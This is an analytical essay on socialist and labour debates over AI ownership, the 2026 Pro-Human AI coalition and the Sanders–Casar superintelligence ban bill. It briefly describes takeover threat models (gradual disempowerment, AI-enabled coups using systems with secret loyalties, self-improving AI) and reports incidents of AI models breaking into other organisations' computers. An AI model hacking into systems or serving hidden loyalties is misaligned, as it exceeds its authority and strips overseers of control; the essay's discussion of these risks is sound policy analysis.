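The researchers argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Competition pushes each company to hand over more decisions to AI, because a firm that waits for human approval falls behind. Rich companies can then lobby for rules that suit them, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue have reason to agree. Elections may continue even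 as voters' influence fades. The researchers think people's loss of influence could become permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

If people's influence depends on someone needing their work, a windfall payment cannot replace that influence, because the recipients have nothing to withhold. Some oil states already show part of this pattern. Their rulers live on oil revenue, need little from their citizens and seldom let them choose a government. Norway remained a democracy, but it was one before it found oil.

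"Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, supports the ownership premise better than most writing on AI safety does, because competition for profit drives much of the handover of decisions to AI that it describes. But governments could also hand over decisions to compete with rival governments, and the paper does not propose abolishing private property.

In "Capital in the 22nd Century", an essay from late 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict how full automation would affect wealth. Most people now own little but can sell their labour, which owners of capital need. If machines could do all the work, nearly all income would go to the machines' owners, and people who started richer could keep pulling ahead. If a rich family's wealth grew by 6 per cent a year and a poorer family's by 3 per cent, the ratio between their fortunes would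 more than quadruple in 50 years.

Trammell and Patel think that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be almost the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They accept much of the socialist diagnosis but would keep private ownership. Their tax would reach fortunes that the Windfall Clause would miss, because the Clause applies only to single companies with unprecedented profits. But the tax would need the agreement of many governments, some of which would gain by attracting the capital that others taxed.

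### An economy that stops at enough

Post-growth economists would change what the economy aims for. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that no one can expect AI to serve human wellbeing if the economy that produces it does not. They say that redistributing income is not enough for economic democracy, because differences in wealth, and therefore in power, remain. That criticism applies to the Windfall Clause. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who predicts that the rich will use AI to replace workers and keep the gains, and blames this on "the capitalist system".

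They propose to replace maximising with satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough without pursuing any single goal to an extreme. Their guide is the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut. Its inner ring marks the least that people need, such as health and education, and its outer ring marks how much damage the planet can take. They would cap AI's energy use or computing power, favour tools for particular problems over agents that act on their own, and guarantee people jobs in care, teaching and environmental repair.

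O'Neill and colleagues' argument linking growth to extinction is weaker than these policy proposals. They claim that developing general AI in a growth economy means training it to pursue exponential growth, but engineers do not train a chatbot to raise GDP. The economy influences which systems companies build, how quickly they release them and what customers use them for. A system trained on a goal other than growth could still go wrong.

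Satisficing may not make a system safe either. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that a machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips might use up vast resources checking that it had counted correctly. The economists' version is more careful because they want the system to meet many limits at once. But engineers would still have to make it understand and respect those limits, which is the technical problem safety researchers already face.

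The cap on computing power and the preference for tools do not depend on this argument, so a safety campaigner could support both and still favour growth in everything else. O'Neill and colleagues treat extinction as a serious possibility and tell other post-growth researchers to pay more attention to it.

### Shares and votes

O'Neill and colleagues suggest several forms of ownership for the leading AI laboratories. The companies could become collectively owned non-profits or worker cooperatives. Governments could nationalise AI development or share it through an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The economists themselves acknowledge that cooperatives have a weakness, since AI affects all of humanity and not only the people who build it. The OpenAI staff who brought back Sam Altman before their share sale in 2023 would have had even more to gain from moving fast if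 they had owned the whole company.

Altman himself had proposed a form of public ownership in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". Large American companies would give 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, in shares, to a national fund. A tax on land would also finance the fund, which would pay every adult citizen in money and shares.

This resembles a plan from the Swedish labour movement. In the 1970s the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large firms should issue new shares each year, worth 20 per cent of their profits, to funds controlled by unions. A firm earning 10 per cent a year on its capital would issue shares worth 2 per cent of that capital annually, so the funds would own a majority of the firm after about 35 years. Employers fought the plan, parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a later government abolished it.

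At Altman's rate, which is higher than Meidner's, a single public body that kept all the shares would have a majority in about 28 years. Altman would instead have distributed the shares among more than 200 million adults, who could hardly act together as owners. Meidner's funds would have voted as a bloc, so they could have replaced the directors. Bernie Sanders's bill would give the government half of the big AI companies much sooner.

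| Proposal | Who gains | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | People who receive donations, if profits become extreme | Its shareholders |
| Altman's fund | All American adults | Existing shareholders, joined by millions of small ones |
| Sanders's bill | The government, through its half share | The same executives and investors, according to the World Socialist Web Site |
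| Meidner's funds | Workers as a group | Unions, after some decades |
| Workers' cooperative | Its staff | Its staff |
| Public laboratory | The public that owns it | A government or an international council |

Critics who make the commodification argument object to selling people their own knowledge as well as to how the profits are divided. Only the last proposal, a public laboratory, would address both objections, because it could provide its models free, as a library lends books. Under the other proposals, companies could go on selling AI in competition with one another.

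### The danger of a single laboratory

Public ownership could also put too much power in one place. In "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who seizes a country needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse to shoot or carry out orders. Capable AI could replace both groups. The researchers worry about AI systems that obey only the person at the top, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

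A single state laboratory would make that last danger much more likely, because the government running it would already command an army. A president planning a coup today would need help from an AI company that could refuse, and other companies could supply systems to the courts and the legislature. Nationalising the whole industry would remove that protection. This is a serious objection to expropriation on its own, and to the CERN-style laboratory if one country came to dominate it.

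Socialists can reply that private ownership is a poor defence against a seizure of power. A few executives already control the leading models, and the three researchers count the heads of AI companies among the people who might seize power. Trotskyists, such as the publishers of the World Socialist Web Site, would add that they want workers to run the industry. They blame the Soviet dictatorship on a bureaucracy that took power from workers, not on public ownership.

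O'Neill and colleagues offer a more practical answer, polycentric governance, the political economist Elinor Ostrom's term for many centres of authority sharing responsibility for a common resource. For AI, that could mean several public laboratories answering to different elected bodies, with their chips under separate control and each laboratory free to inspect the others. Because the public would own all of them, they would also have less reason to race. But the laboratories would have to be truly independent, since having several would add little safety if their directors all owed their jobs to the same president.

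Nationalising AI would not end rivalry between countries, and could strengthen it. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (Deranty and Corbin, 2022), a review of social science research, names this rivalry and the pursuit of profit as forces that shape AI. An international laboratory might weaken both forces, but the United States and China would have to trust it with a technology that each wants for its own armed forces.

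Workers would also have to win control while companies and governments still needed their labour. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, strikes would give workers no leverage once machines ran the economy. O'Keefe's proposal has a similar deadline, because a company is most likely to promise away its windfall before it expects one.

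## The Pro-Human coalition of left, right and labour

Workers who want control over AI have to find allies quickly, while companies still need their labour. In 2026 several American unions joined an alliance that also included evangelical Christians, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former White House adviser. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for the six-month pause in 2023, brought them together. Its staff think the alliance proves that people of every political view want AI under control. The World Socialist Web Site argues that union leaders are giving the far right credibility.

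### How the alliance formed

In October 2025 the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supported the work. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the businessman Richard Branson, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023 extinction warning but did not sign this statement.

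The institute then invited about 90 political, religious and labour figures to a New Orleans hotel. The meeting was so secret that guests learned who else was coming only when they walked into the room, according to The Verge Today (2026). The Verge Today dates the meeting to early January, but the resulting text is dated 26 to 28 January. The organisers deliberately left out industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to remarks by the institute's Emilia Javorsky summarised in Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

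The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute published on 4 March. Its backers, listed by Hardin (2026) in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed. The institute was already spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states under the slogan "Protect What's Human".

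On 15 September nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the institute's Pro-Human Assembly, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders told them that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", and Bannon spoke straight after him. The other speakers included AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, the leaders of the teachers' and actors' unions, and several Republican members of Congress. A day earlier, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

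On the day of the assembly, more than 50 organisations launched another body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, announced in Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). News reports sometimes confuse these initiatives. For example, Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* credits the assembly with producing the declaration, which was six months older. The table lists them separately and adds an October protest that many people associate with the same movement.

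| Initiative | Organiser | Who joined | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Scientists, broadcasters, business people and former officials | A prohibition on superintelligence |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 42 organisations by September, three of them union bodies | A list of principles |
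| Pro-Human AI Coalition, September 2026 | Project Liberty, the institute and others | More than 50 organisations | Joint work on policy, technology and markets |
| National walkout, October 2026 | Irreplaceable, a campaign group | 22 partners, mostly progressive groups, and one of them a union | A freeze on AI development |

### What the declaration says about power, jobs and ownership

The declaration published by the Future of Life Institute has 33 principles in five groups, although Dawn reports 34. They include an off-switch for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content and a ban on treating AI as a legal person. The table covers the principles that bear most directly on the left critique.

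| Subject | What the declaration asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | No AI monopolies, no bailouts, no undue company influence over regulation | How to break up a monopoly |
| Jobs | Broad sharing of AI's benefits, and democratic support for decisions about its role in changing work | Wages, dismissals, unions and collective bargaining |
| Liability | Legal responsibility for developers and for those who deploy their systems, and criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases | The size of the penalties |
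| Superintelligence | A prohibition on the same two conditions as in 2025 | Who would enforce it |
| Ownership | People's power over their personal data | Who owns the companies, models and data centres |

The declaration does not specify who should own AI companies. It objects to monopolies partly because they "imperil entrepreneurship", which implies that private business would continue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete with one another, and a market with ten such companies would satisfy the principle on monopolies even better. But under the ownership premise, competition causes the danger, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, extra competitors usually make a disaster more likely. The prohibition on superintelligence would limit that danger only if someone enforced it.

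One principle is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". A socialist could cite the need for democratic support to argue for taking OpenAI into public ownership after an election, and a conservative could cite the rejection of government decree to argue against it. This vagueness probably made it easier for both to sign. The signatories also agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so none has promised to support every one.

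The lack of a bargaining right is more surprising, because three union bodies signed. The preamble condemns a future in which machines replace people in most jobs, but no principle gives staff a right to negotiate over a system their employer brings in. SAG-AFTRA had already won terms by itself that were more definite, and worth more to actors, than anything in the declaration. After a 118-day strike in 2023, film and television studios agreed to get an actor's consent before making a digital copy of her, and to pay her for its use.

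### The charge of helping the far right

Joseph Kishore argues against the alliance in the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), published the day after the assembly. He accuses Sanders and the union leaders of giving political legitimacy to fascists. His examples include Bannon and Amy Kremer, whose earlier organisation held the Washington rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He also thinks the alliance diverts the growing anger at Trump and both parties into something harmless. He says the institute depends on the same billionaires its speakers attack.

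Bannon's speech is good evidence for the charge about legitimacy. At an event about protecting human beings, he called for expelling scientists because of their nationality, telling the assembly to take all Chinese nationals out of American AI laboratories and send them back to China. Sanders and the head of the AFL-CIO had agreed to appear with him. Sanders wanted the opposite policy, a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, took this split as a sign that the speakers agreed on little beyond the need for stronger safeguards.

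Sharing a platform can change how an audience sees a speaker, even when the speakers don't share a political programme. A teacher who trusts her union's president may take Bannon more seriously after seeing them at the same event. The effect can also run the other way, since some of Bannon's followers will have heard a union leader explain why workers need protection from their employers. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

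Kishore's claim that the aim is to "disorient and demobilize" opposition is harder to accept, because it concerns what Sanders and Shuler intended. Sanders used his speech to call Trump's ignorance about AI embarrassing. In June, the World Socialist Web Site had described a developing alignment between Trump, the owners of AI companies and Sanders over public shareholding, but by September Trump was ridiculing the assembly's cause. A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, because union leaders have limited time and meeting Republican senators leaves them less of it for organising data-centre staff.

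Three months before the assembly, Shuler told Axios, "You're either with workers or you're with millionaires" (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026). By that standard, she should have had doubts about the allies she joined in September. But her public case for acting on AI does not depend on the alliance. In Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), she calls the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous". If she believes that, she has a reason to speak wherever legislators are listening.

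Some of the left's objections are not about Bannon. Nathalie Maréchal's complaint about progressives who befriend effective altruists also applies to the institute. Sophie Song, a researcher and organiser, told the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that unions want workers to have decision-making power over technology, and that a report by Sanders on AI and jobs had left out their voice. She was not discussing the declaration, but it has the same gap.

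### United fronts and popular fronts

Marxists have argued about alliances like this one for a century. In a *united front*, workers' organisations that disagree about much else act together for a specific purpose, such as defending a strike or stopping a fascist march. Each keeps its own programme and can criticise the others. The Communist International, which coordinated communist parties from Moscow, adopted the tactic in the early 1920s.

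Leon Trotsky urged German Communists and Social Democrats to form a united front against Hitler. The two parties together won 37 per cent of the vote in the November 1932 election, while the Nazis won 33. But the Communists called the Social Democrats "social fascists" and refused to work with their leaders. Hitler took power less than three months after the election and banned both parties. Trotsky's followers, including the publishers of the World Socialist Web Site, still treat this as proof that workers' parties must be able to cooperate without merging.

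A *popular front* is a cross-class coalition of workers' parties and parties that defend private property. The Communist International switched to this strategy in 1935. In France, Socialists and Communists allied with the Radicals, a party of shopkeepers, farmers and professionals, and won the 1936 election. A huge wave of strikes then won a 40-hour week and two weeks of paid holiday. Trotsky objected that the workers' parties would have to hold back their own supporters to keep the Radicals in the alliance. In 1938 a Radical prime minister, Édouard Daladier, loosened the 40-hour week and defeated a general strike against his decrees. But the French kept their paid holidays, so reformers can cite the same history in favour of broad alliances.

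The objection to popular fronts is that members can put into a common programme only what the least radical of them will accept, so the workers' side gives up its most important demands before it faces an opponent. The declaration fits this description, since unions signed a text that calls for broadly shared prosperity but does not mention unions.

The comparison is poor in other respects. The French parties had to vote for one government and one budget, but the declaration's signatories can campaign for anything they like, as members of a united front can. The popular fronts also included liberals in an alliance against fascism, whereas Kishore accuses Sanders of allying with fascists against AI companies. A socialist who thought the French alliance was right could therefore still share his objection.

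A front of workers' organisations alone would not agree about AI either. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, and other union leaders told Axios in June that they opposed the moratorium on new data centres that Sanders supports. Unions of builders and electricians want the construction work. Kremer's group, Humans First, was running a 35-stop bus tour against data centres, so on this issue Sanders had more in common with Kremer, an organiser of Trump's rally, than with these union leaders. Builders can already get jobs on data centres. A Marxist could answer that a public housing programme would give them as much work, but no such programme exists.

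### Who pays for the institute

Kishore is right that very rich men have paid for the institute, but he gets some details wrong. He says it was launched with $10 million from Musk in 2015, but it was founded in 2014, and Musk's money paid for grants to AI safety researchers. Kishore also puts Musk on the board, but the institute listed him as an outside adviser. Reuters reported in 2023 that Musk's foundation was still a major donor. Musk now owns a large AI company, and the institute kept him out of the New Orleans meeting.

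Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave much more. Kishore puts his 2021 gift at about $665 million in cryptocurrency, more than 80 times the budget of the "Protect What's Human" advertisements. Buterin's wealth is relevant to an argument about who can afford to start a movement. But when Sanders stood with union leaders in April, the "oligarchs" he named were Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison, not Buterin.

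Jaan Tallinn's connection is more awkward because he co-founded the institute and later led Anthropic's first large investment round. A prohibition on superintelligence could cost him a great deal of money. The institute called for one anyway, which suggests that his investment has not determined its policy on the question that matters most to Anthropic.

Kishore's charge about antisemitism concerns Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish publication that spreads conspiracy theories about Jews. In 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation that the publication had created. The Swedish magazine Expo exposed the offer in January 2023. The institute replied that it had already withdrawn the offer after looking further into the outlet, and had paid nothing. Kishore's sentence is accurate, since he says only that the institute offered the money, but it will mislead readers who do not know about the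 withdrawal. The episode shows careless vetting but is weak evidence of sympathy for the far right.

The coalition that launched in September gives Kishore's argument about money better support than Musk's old donation does. The Pro-Human AI Coalition names five organisations on its steering committee:

- the Future of Life Institute
- Project Liberty, founded by the property billionaire Frank McCourt
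- the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar
- Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded
- Ergo Impact, whose co-founder Max Henderson also helped to found the coalition

None of the five is a union. The coalition complains that a handful of corporations are deciding "who owns our memories and data" and who captures the value. Its proposed remedies are building open AI systems, coordinating policy and creating demand for better products, none of which would change who owns the existing companies.

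### The case for a broad alliance

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, told Scripps News that the one thing the participants at the assembly had in common was that they were people. He thinks AI threatens interests that everyone shares. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, described the opponent as a small number of powerful companies that openly say they want to build machines able to replace every human job. On this view, the important division is between those companies and nearly everyone else. A Marxist would agree that the companies are few, but would add that many of the declaration's supporters are also employers and might want to replace some of their own workers.

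The rules of Congress also provide a simpler argument for a coalition. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote by prolonging debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all of them vote. If Democrats held 50 Senate seats and all backed a bill to restrain AI companies, they would need ten Republicans to pass it and 17 to override a veto by Trump. A campaign that only the left supports cannot reach either number. This argument applies to a law on liability or a prohibition on superintelligence, but not to public ownership, which those 17 Republicans would almost certainly reject.

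Safety campaigners also have too few supporters of their own. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By then Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million. The article argues that researchers spent years trying to persuade officials in private and left the public to lobbyists and populists. It recommends that campaigners start from what people already feel, such as fear for their jobs or children.

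Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it joins with groups that have power of their own. He called lost jobs, surveillance and data centres the symptoms, and said the disease was a set of unaccountable billionaires trying to concentrate power in their companies. His view is close to the ownership premise. But McCoy works for the same organisation as Kremer, and the guardrails he wants would restrict some of what the billionaires can do without taking anything else from them.

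The commentator Anton Leicht warns that a popular movement will drop the danger safety campaigners care about most. He expects people to turn out for a moratorium on data centres or a law to protect children, and legislators to pass those measures but do nothing about extinction. Transformer replies that campaigners have little to lose, because the public already ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI. The ranking comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists that signed the declaration, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the same finding.

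The declaration is a partial test of Leicht's prediction. So far the safety campaigners have changed their vocabulary but kept their main demand. The declaration never uses the word "extinction", and a fifth of its 33 principles are about children, families and honest chatbots, but the third principle is a prohibition on superintelligence. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters that the Future of Life Institute published with the text, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proved it safe.

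A reader who commented on the Transformer article had the opposite worry to Kishore's. The reader argued that Republicans will oppose the movement out of habit if it looks like one more left-wing cause, and that a purely left-wing movement will not sway a right-wing administration. The reader cited Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land, which failed after many of Trump's own supporters turned against it. Trump's response to the assembly shows that conservative allies do not guarantee success, but they do make it harder for him to present the issue as a quarrel with the left.

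AI regulation also divides the right. Neil Chilson, who was chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission in Trump's first term, compared calls for it to AT&T's request for regulation in 1913, which he said won the telephone company a 70-year monopoly. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reports his remark alongside one by Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who told the assembly that he feared mass unemployment and believed in the dignity of work. The institute is trying to win over religious conservatives, who can vote differently on AI from free-market conservatives.

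A broad coalition does not have to include the far right. Early in 2026 PauseAI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI development, marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that calls for citizens' assemblies with legal force. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 and describes people worried about safety, labour, art and democracy. The organisers did not need to settle which danger was worst. But the crowd was small, and Britain has no filibuster to overcome, so the march is not much of a guide to what could pass in Washington.

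### The walkout, the lawsuit and the states

Kishore reports that the assembly launched the campaign for a national walkout on 20 October. The organiser was a separate group, and the partners named in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* look quite different from the speakers at the assembly. They include the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change, the Women's March, and National Nurses United, the largest union of American nurses. None of the 22 partners is a conservative organisation. The Future of Life Institute is not on the list either, and only three of the partners had signed its declaration.

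Protests took place in more than 50 American cities, according to France 24 figures cited in UA.News' *Протесты против развития ИИ прошли в более чем 50 городах США*. Activists in San Francisco rallied outside OpenAI (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now’*, 2026). In Boston, students left their classes and gathered at the State House, where the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association demanded "educators, not ed-tech" (Boston 25 News, *From classrooms to State House*, 2026). The Colorado organisers wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres (Denver7, *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*).

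These reports describe students and demonstrators. Students who miss lectures do not disrupt an AI company, whereas a strike by the electricians who build data centres could delay it for months. But the electricians' leaders are among those with most to lose from a freeze. The walkout still counts against Kishore's fear that the assembly would demobilise people, since tens of protests followed the assembly within five weeks. It also shows that a coalition without the political right could organise large protests, but not whether it could win a vote.

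By mid-November, Irreplaceable's education fund had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. Its co-plaintiffs, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, had all signed the declaration. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, the groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community, by knowingly developing systems they may not be able to control. They want the court to stop the companies from developing and releasing new models. Phil Aroneanu, who founded Irreplaceable, said the public should have "a say and a stake" in AI's future, though the groups have not asked the court for shares in the companies.

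The Pro-Human AI Coalition is targeting state legislatures, most of which begin their sessions in January. The institute has some experience at the state level. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida directed state agencies to work with it on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This is a real gain that a campaign with a socialist reputation would have struggled to get from a Republican governor, but it is very small compared with a prohibition on superintelligence.

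### What each partner got

The alliance has won attention, more than a million signatures on the declaration and the support of some Republicans, but when the assembly met, it had not won a federal law. House Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that companies, not Congress, should police AI safety. The closest the House had come to acting was a bill to protect households near data centres from higher electricity costs. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* had predicted in the spring that a broad coalition of AI sceptics would be hard to assemble, but the coalition has had more difficulty agreeing on a policy than forming.

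Some partners gave up more than others. Safety campaigners kept the prohibition on superintelligence. Religious conservatives got principles on family, faith and children, and a ban on legal personhood for machines. Unions got a sentence about sharing prosperity and another about democratic decisions. This supports the alliance premise better than the history of Musk's donations does, because it shows what happened to labour's demands when unions joined a coalition with people who do not share them. The outcome may also reflect what the unions asked for. The American Federation of Teachers had accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 to train teachers in AI, so at least one union was already cooperating with the companies.

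Unions can still use the alliance for their own ends, since signing the declaration did not stop them from speaking out on any issue, and the state sessions will give them an opportunity. Conservative members have already endorsed making developers liable for harm, so they could support a bill that does so without conceding anything new. If unions also sought a bill requiring employers to negotiate with staff before automating their jobs, Roy and his colleagues would have to decide whether the dignity of work includes a right to bargain over it.

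## The proposed superintelligence ban and the socialist dispute over it

The Pro-Human declaration called for a prohibition on superintelligence but did not specify who would enforce it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want a new federal department to enforce a ban. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also halt work on other advanced AI until the department had its rules in place. It would not change who owns the AI companies. Socialists disagree about whether the danger from superintelligence is real.

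When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, Sanders's office cited incidents that summer in which AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' computers, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Six days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". By the time Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September, the risk of extinction was national news.

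### What the bill would forbid

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. In a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version they introduced covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Under the earlier definition, a lawyer could argue that chatbots already on sale qualify because they match people at a broad range of tasks.

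An AI system would also count as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A program that only designed viruses might qualify, though nobody would ordinarily call it superintelligent. Officials would have to judge whether a system had this ability before it was seen using it. Anthropic's tests had not settled whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon, which suggests how hard such judgments are.

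The trigger for the temporary pause is easier to measure. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a figure the department's head would adjust every year. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would need about 29 days to reach it. The European Union presumes that models pose systemic risks based on the same threshold.

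During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covers, or release new ones. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a deployed model to refuse dangerous requests, so Congress would need to make an exception for repairs. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. A president could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty, or help end it sooner by quickly filling them with people from the industry.

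After the pause, companies would need the government's permission both to develop advanced models and to release them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled. Individuals who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its charter and have to dissolve, a penalty the bill calls the "corporate death penalty".

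Casar said the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* defines as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The plan depends on those agreements because an American law cannot stop laboratories in other countries.

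Some AI company employees want the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their employers want milder restrictions. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts the approach OpenAI has described, in which limits on AI rise gradually as safety techniques improve, with the permanent limit Sanders wants.

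### The bill in December

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare one (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), and no vote followed the speech. The Senate bill had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it.

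Sanders will then have more allies. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda on the first day. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, has backed similar proposals (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*). Sanders expects to chair the health, education and labour committee, where he could hold hearings on AI and jobs. But his last bill went to a different committee, and a filibuster or a veto could still stop a new one. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

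The public is more favourable than Congress. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. This is compatible with the finding that people rank extinction last among their worries about AI. A voter can believe AI might kill everyone and still worry more about her job, just as people who accept the risk of nuclear war seldom vote on it.

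### Data centres and construction jobs

Sanders had campaigned on AI for months before he turned to data centres. In October 2025, as Gioino notes, a report from his office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. On 25 March 2026 he introduced a bill to stop companies from building data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards, and he announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. Their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quoted the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter in support.

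PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* reports that Sanders named several conditions for lifting the moratorium. The government would have to approve AI products before release. Data centres could not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. The gains from AI and robotics would have to benefit ordinary Americans, "not just the billionaire owners of the industry".

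The last condition goes further than any of the Pro-Human declaration's demands on the companies, because it would have made new construction depend on how the profits were shared. The pause in the September bill has no such condition. Companies could resume once the department was working and had written its safety rules, even if all the profits went to existing shareholders. Sanders has kept the economic demand in a separate bill.

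The moratorium also divided the unions. The builders and electricians who opposed it would lose contracts this year that they can already identify. Any benefit would go to people such as call-centre workers whose jobs AI might otherwise replace. These workers cannot know whether a particular data centre would have eliminated their jobs, so they have less reason to call a senator about it. A labour federation that represents both groups will therefore hear much more from the builders and electricians.

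A ban on superintelligence avoids part of this dispute because it restricts what companies develop, not whether they can build data centres. But a pause on training would reduce demand for new data centres, even if companies still needed some to run the models they already sold, so electricians might lose the same contracts anyway. Meanwhile, voters have acted without Congress, passing 46 of the 47 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November.

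### The argument among socialists

Coxon's resignation annoyed parts of the left. Richard Seymour, a British socialist author, called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and said technology executives had spent more than a decade using it for publicity. Nathan Robinson of Current Affairs asked how AI would kill everyone, and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory to make a virus.

Phillips (2026) answers them both in the Jacobin article *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*. Leigh Phillips is a science writer who has also argued for a planned economy. He grants that suspicion is reasonable after the hype over cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, and after false alarms such as the fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and swallow the earth. But he points out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf does come. He argues that anyone who suspects criti-hype,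 Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that helps sell a product, still has to examine the evidence of danger.

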